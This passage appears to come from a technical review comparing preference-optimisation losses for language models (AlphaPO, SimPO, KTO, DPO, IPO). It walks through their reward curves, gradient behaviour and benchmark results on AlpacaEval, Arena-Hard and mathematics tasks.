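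r(y) = β · (1 − π(y)^(−α/|y|)) / α

As α approaches 0, the formula becomes SimPO's. The slope of the reward with respect to s, the answer's average log-probability per token, is β · exp(−αs). With a positive α, the reward saturates, rising steeply for unlikely answers and more slowly as they become likelier. If α is negative, the reward is flattest for the least likely answers.

Gupta and colleagues calculate the effect on the gradient for two one-token answers with log-probabilities of −1 and −2. They set β to 1, use no margin, and assume that one model weight affects both probabilities equally. The table shows the size of the gradient.

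| α | Preferred answer already likelier | Rejected answer likelier |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0 (SimPO) | 1.26 | 3.41 |
| 0.25 | 1.63 | 7.05 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 0.00000002 | 383 |

A large positive α produces almost no update for pairs that the model already ranks correctly and extremely strong updates for the rest. A large negative α produces weak updates for both.

In training runs on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B with α between −2 and 2, displacement was largest when α was near 0 and smaller at both extremes. But the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate peaked at an α of 0.25 for Mistral and Llama 3 and 0.1 for Gemma, and fell on either side, more steeply for negative values. The settings with the least displacement therefore did not have the highest win rates, perhaps because the model learned little from the pairs.

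For the main comparison, Gupta and colleagues had each model generate five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt. An existing reward model, PairRM or ArmoRM, selected the best and worst answers as the training pair, so its errors could still affect the labels. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Model and labeller | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, SimPO | AlpacaEval, AlphaPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Arena-Hard, AlphaPO |
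|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PairRM | 22.0% | 29.7% | 33.0% | 14.8% | 21.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 39.2% | 42.1% | 45.4% | 34.1% | 32.8% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 47.2% | 51.7% | 53.0% | 35.5% | 35.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | 67.8% | 73.7% | 74.1% | 60.7% | 59.0% | 57.7% |

With PairRM, AlphaPO scores 3.3 points higher than SimPO on AlpacaEval for both models. Its other AlpacaEval gains are no larger than the standard error of about 1.4 points. On Arena-Hard, AlphaPO scores 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than SimPO in three settings and 1.3 points lower on Gemma, but the confidence intervals overlap in every case.

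The larger gains can't all be credited to the curve's shape. For Mistral, AlphaPO also used a learning rate 40% higher than SimPO's, and for Llama 3 with PairRM, its margin was nearly twice as large relative to β. Only the Gemma runs changed α alone. In those runs, the length-controlled win rate rose by 0.4 points, while the uncorrected win rate fell from 67.4% to 65.9%.

The same experiments suggest that direct methods can overoptimise. Neither SimPO nor AlphaPO has a KL penalty, and their KL divergence from the starting model rose and then levelled off as training continued. A larger divergence did not reliably raise the win rate, and Gupta and colleagues recommend stopping early. They add that longer training worsens displacement and the tendency to widen the gap between two answers at the expense of quality, a decline that a developer tracking only the gap would miss.

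### A curve from prospect theory

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took their curve from research on how people value gains and losses. In prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge an outcome z against a reference point z₀. Experiments with gambles gave these typical values:

gain: (z − z₀)^0.88

loss: −2.25 · (z₀ − z)^0.88

A gain of $100 is then worth about 58 and a loss of $100 about −129. The curve also flattens as gains or losses grow, so the second $100 matters less than the first.

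KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, not a comparison. Its outcome is the log-ratio r = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), and its reference point is an estimate of the current KL divergence. The exponent of 0.88 made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with a sigmoid. Training maximises

good answers: λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀))

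bad answers: λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r))

The weights λ_D and λ_U replace loss aversion. If they are equal, the curve is symmetric for gains and losses, and only the reference point and the flattening remain from prospect theory.

KTO therefore applies PAR's curve to a log-ratio, while DPO applies the log-sigmoid that LSC uses. As with PAR and LSC, the two curves differ most at low values, so when a label conflicts strongly with the model's probabilities, KTO makes almost no update and DPO makes a large one. KTO's small update limits the harm from wrong labels, but it also means the model learns little from correctly labeled examples that are difficult.

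Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when they made KTO's training data by splitting DPO's pairs into separate good and bad answers. KTO could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer good answers.

They also tested a broader claim, that losses which measure the implicit reward against a reference point work better than others. This family includes DPO and a version of PPO that they ran on existing answers, with a reward of +1 for each preferred answer and −1 for each rejected one. They compared these with two methods outside the family on seven Pythia and Llama models, using GPT-4 to judge the models' answers against those that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets. The two methods in the family did at least as well as the others at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only for models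 with at least 13 billion parameters.

These results don't isolate the effect of the loss-averse curve, because KTO differs from DPO in its labels and reference point as well as its curve, and the broader family includes any curve that never falls. PPO with rewards of +1 and −1 did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, which suggests that fine detail in the reward matters little. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single loss is best everywhere.

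### Testing the curve on its own

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison, in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tuned eight direct methods on the same data, usually trying at least six values of β and up to four learning rates for each. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO won 19.0% of Arena-Hard comparisons and IPO won 19.1%. On a summarisation task with a smaller Llama, DPO won 91.2% and IPO won 91.4%.

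The tuned values of β may explain why two such different curves performed alike. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best β was 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO, which puts IPO's target for h at 500. If training raises h from 0 to 100, DPO's push on the pair weakens by about 15% and IPO's by 20%, so both losses are still close to straight lines. IPO's protection against unlimited drift would take effect only much later.

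In all four of their Llama and Mistral settings, both methods did best with a β above the lowest value they tried, as one would expect if too weak a penalty leads to overoptimisation.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also changed the curve while keeping the pairwise loss and the data the same. They tried AlphaPO's curve without the margin, and −β · π_ref(y)/π(y), which replaces DPO's implicit reward if the penalty is KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of the usual KL(π ‖ π_ref). They trained Qwen2.5 models on pairs of mathematics solutions and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks, so they did not use a judge.

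| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| DPO | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| DPO with the other KL direction | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| IPO | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| AlphaPO, α = 2 | 29.5% | 31.6% |

AlphaPO scores 0.5 points higher than SimPO on the smaller model and 0.1 points higher on the larger one, differences about the size of the variation between random seeds. The best α on this task was 2, far above the best value in Gupta and colleagues' chat experiments, so a setting that hurts on one task may be the best on another.

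Changing the direction of the KL penalty lowered DPO's scores by 3.4 and 4.4 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried fewer learning rates for this version, but the drop is probably too large for that to explain. A more likely reason is that this curve becomes extremely steep for long answers. If training lowers the log-probability of a 200-token answer by 20, the ratio π_ref/π is about 485 million. AlphaPO averages over tokens first, which reduces the change to 0.1 per token and the ratio to 1.1. This may be why a similar curve does no harm there.

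Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the curve matters less than whether a method compares the two answers or scores each one separately. On Llama-3.1-8B, the four methods that compare answers had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard, and the four that score them separately had win rates of 13.5% to 17.3%. They say this is because separate scoring can waste training on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't change how the answers compare. The difference was small or absent on the summarisation task and on a three-billion-parameter model.

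Their mathematics results qualify that conclusion. On the 14-billion-parameter model, switching from comparison to separate scoring lowered the score by 2.4 points with AlphaPO's curve and by 0.9 with the reversed-KL curve. Both drops were smaller than the 4.4 points that DPO lost when only its curve changed.
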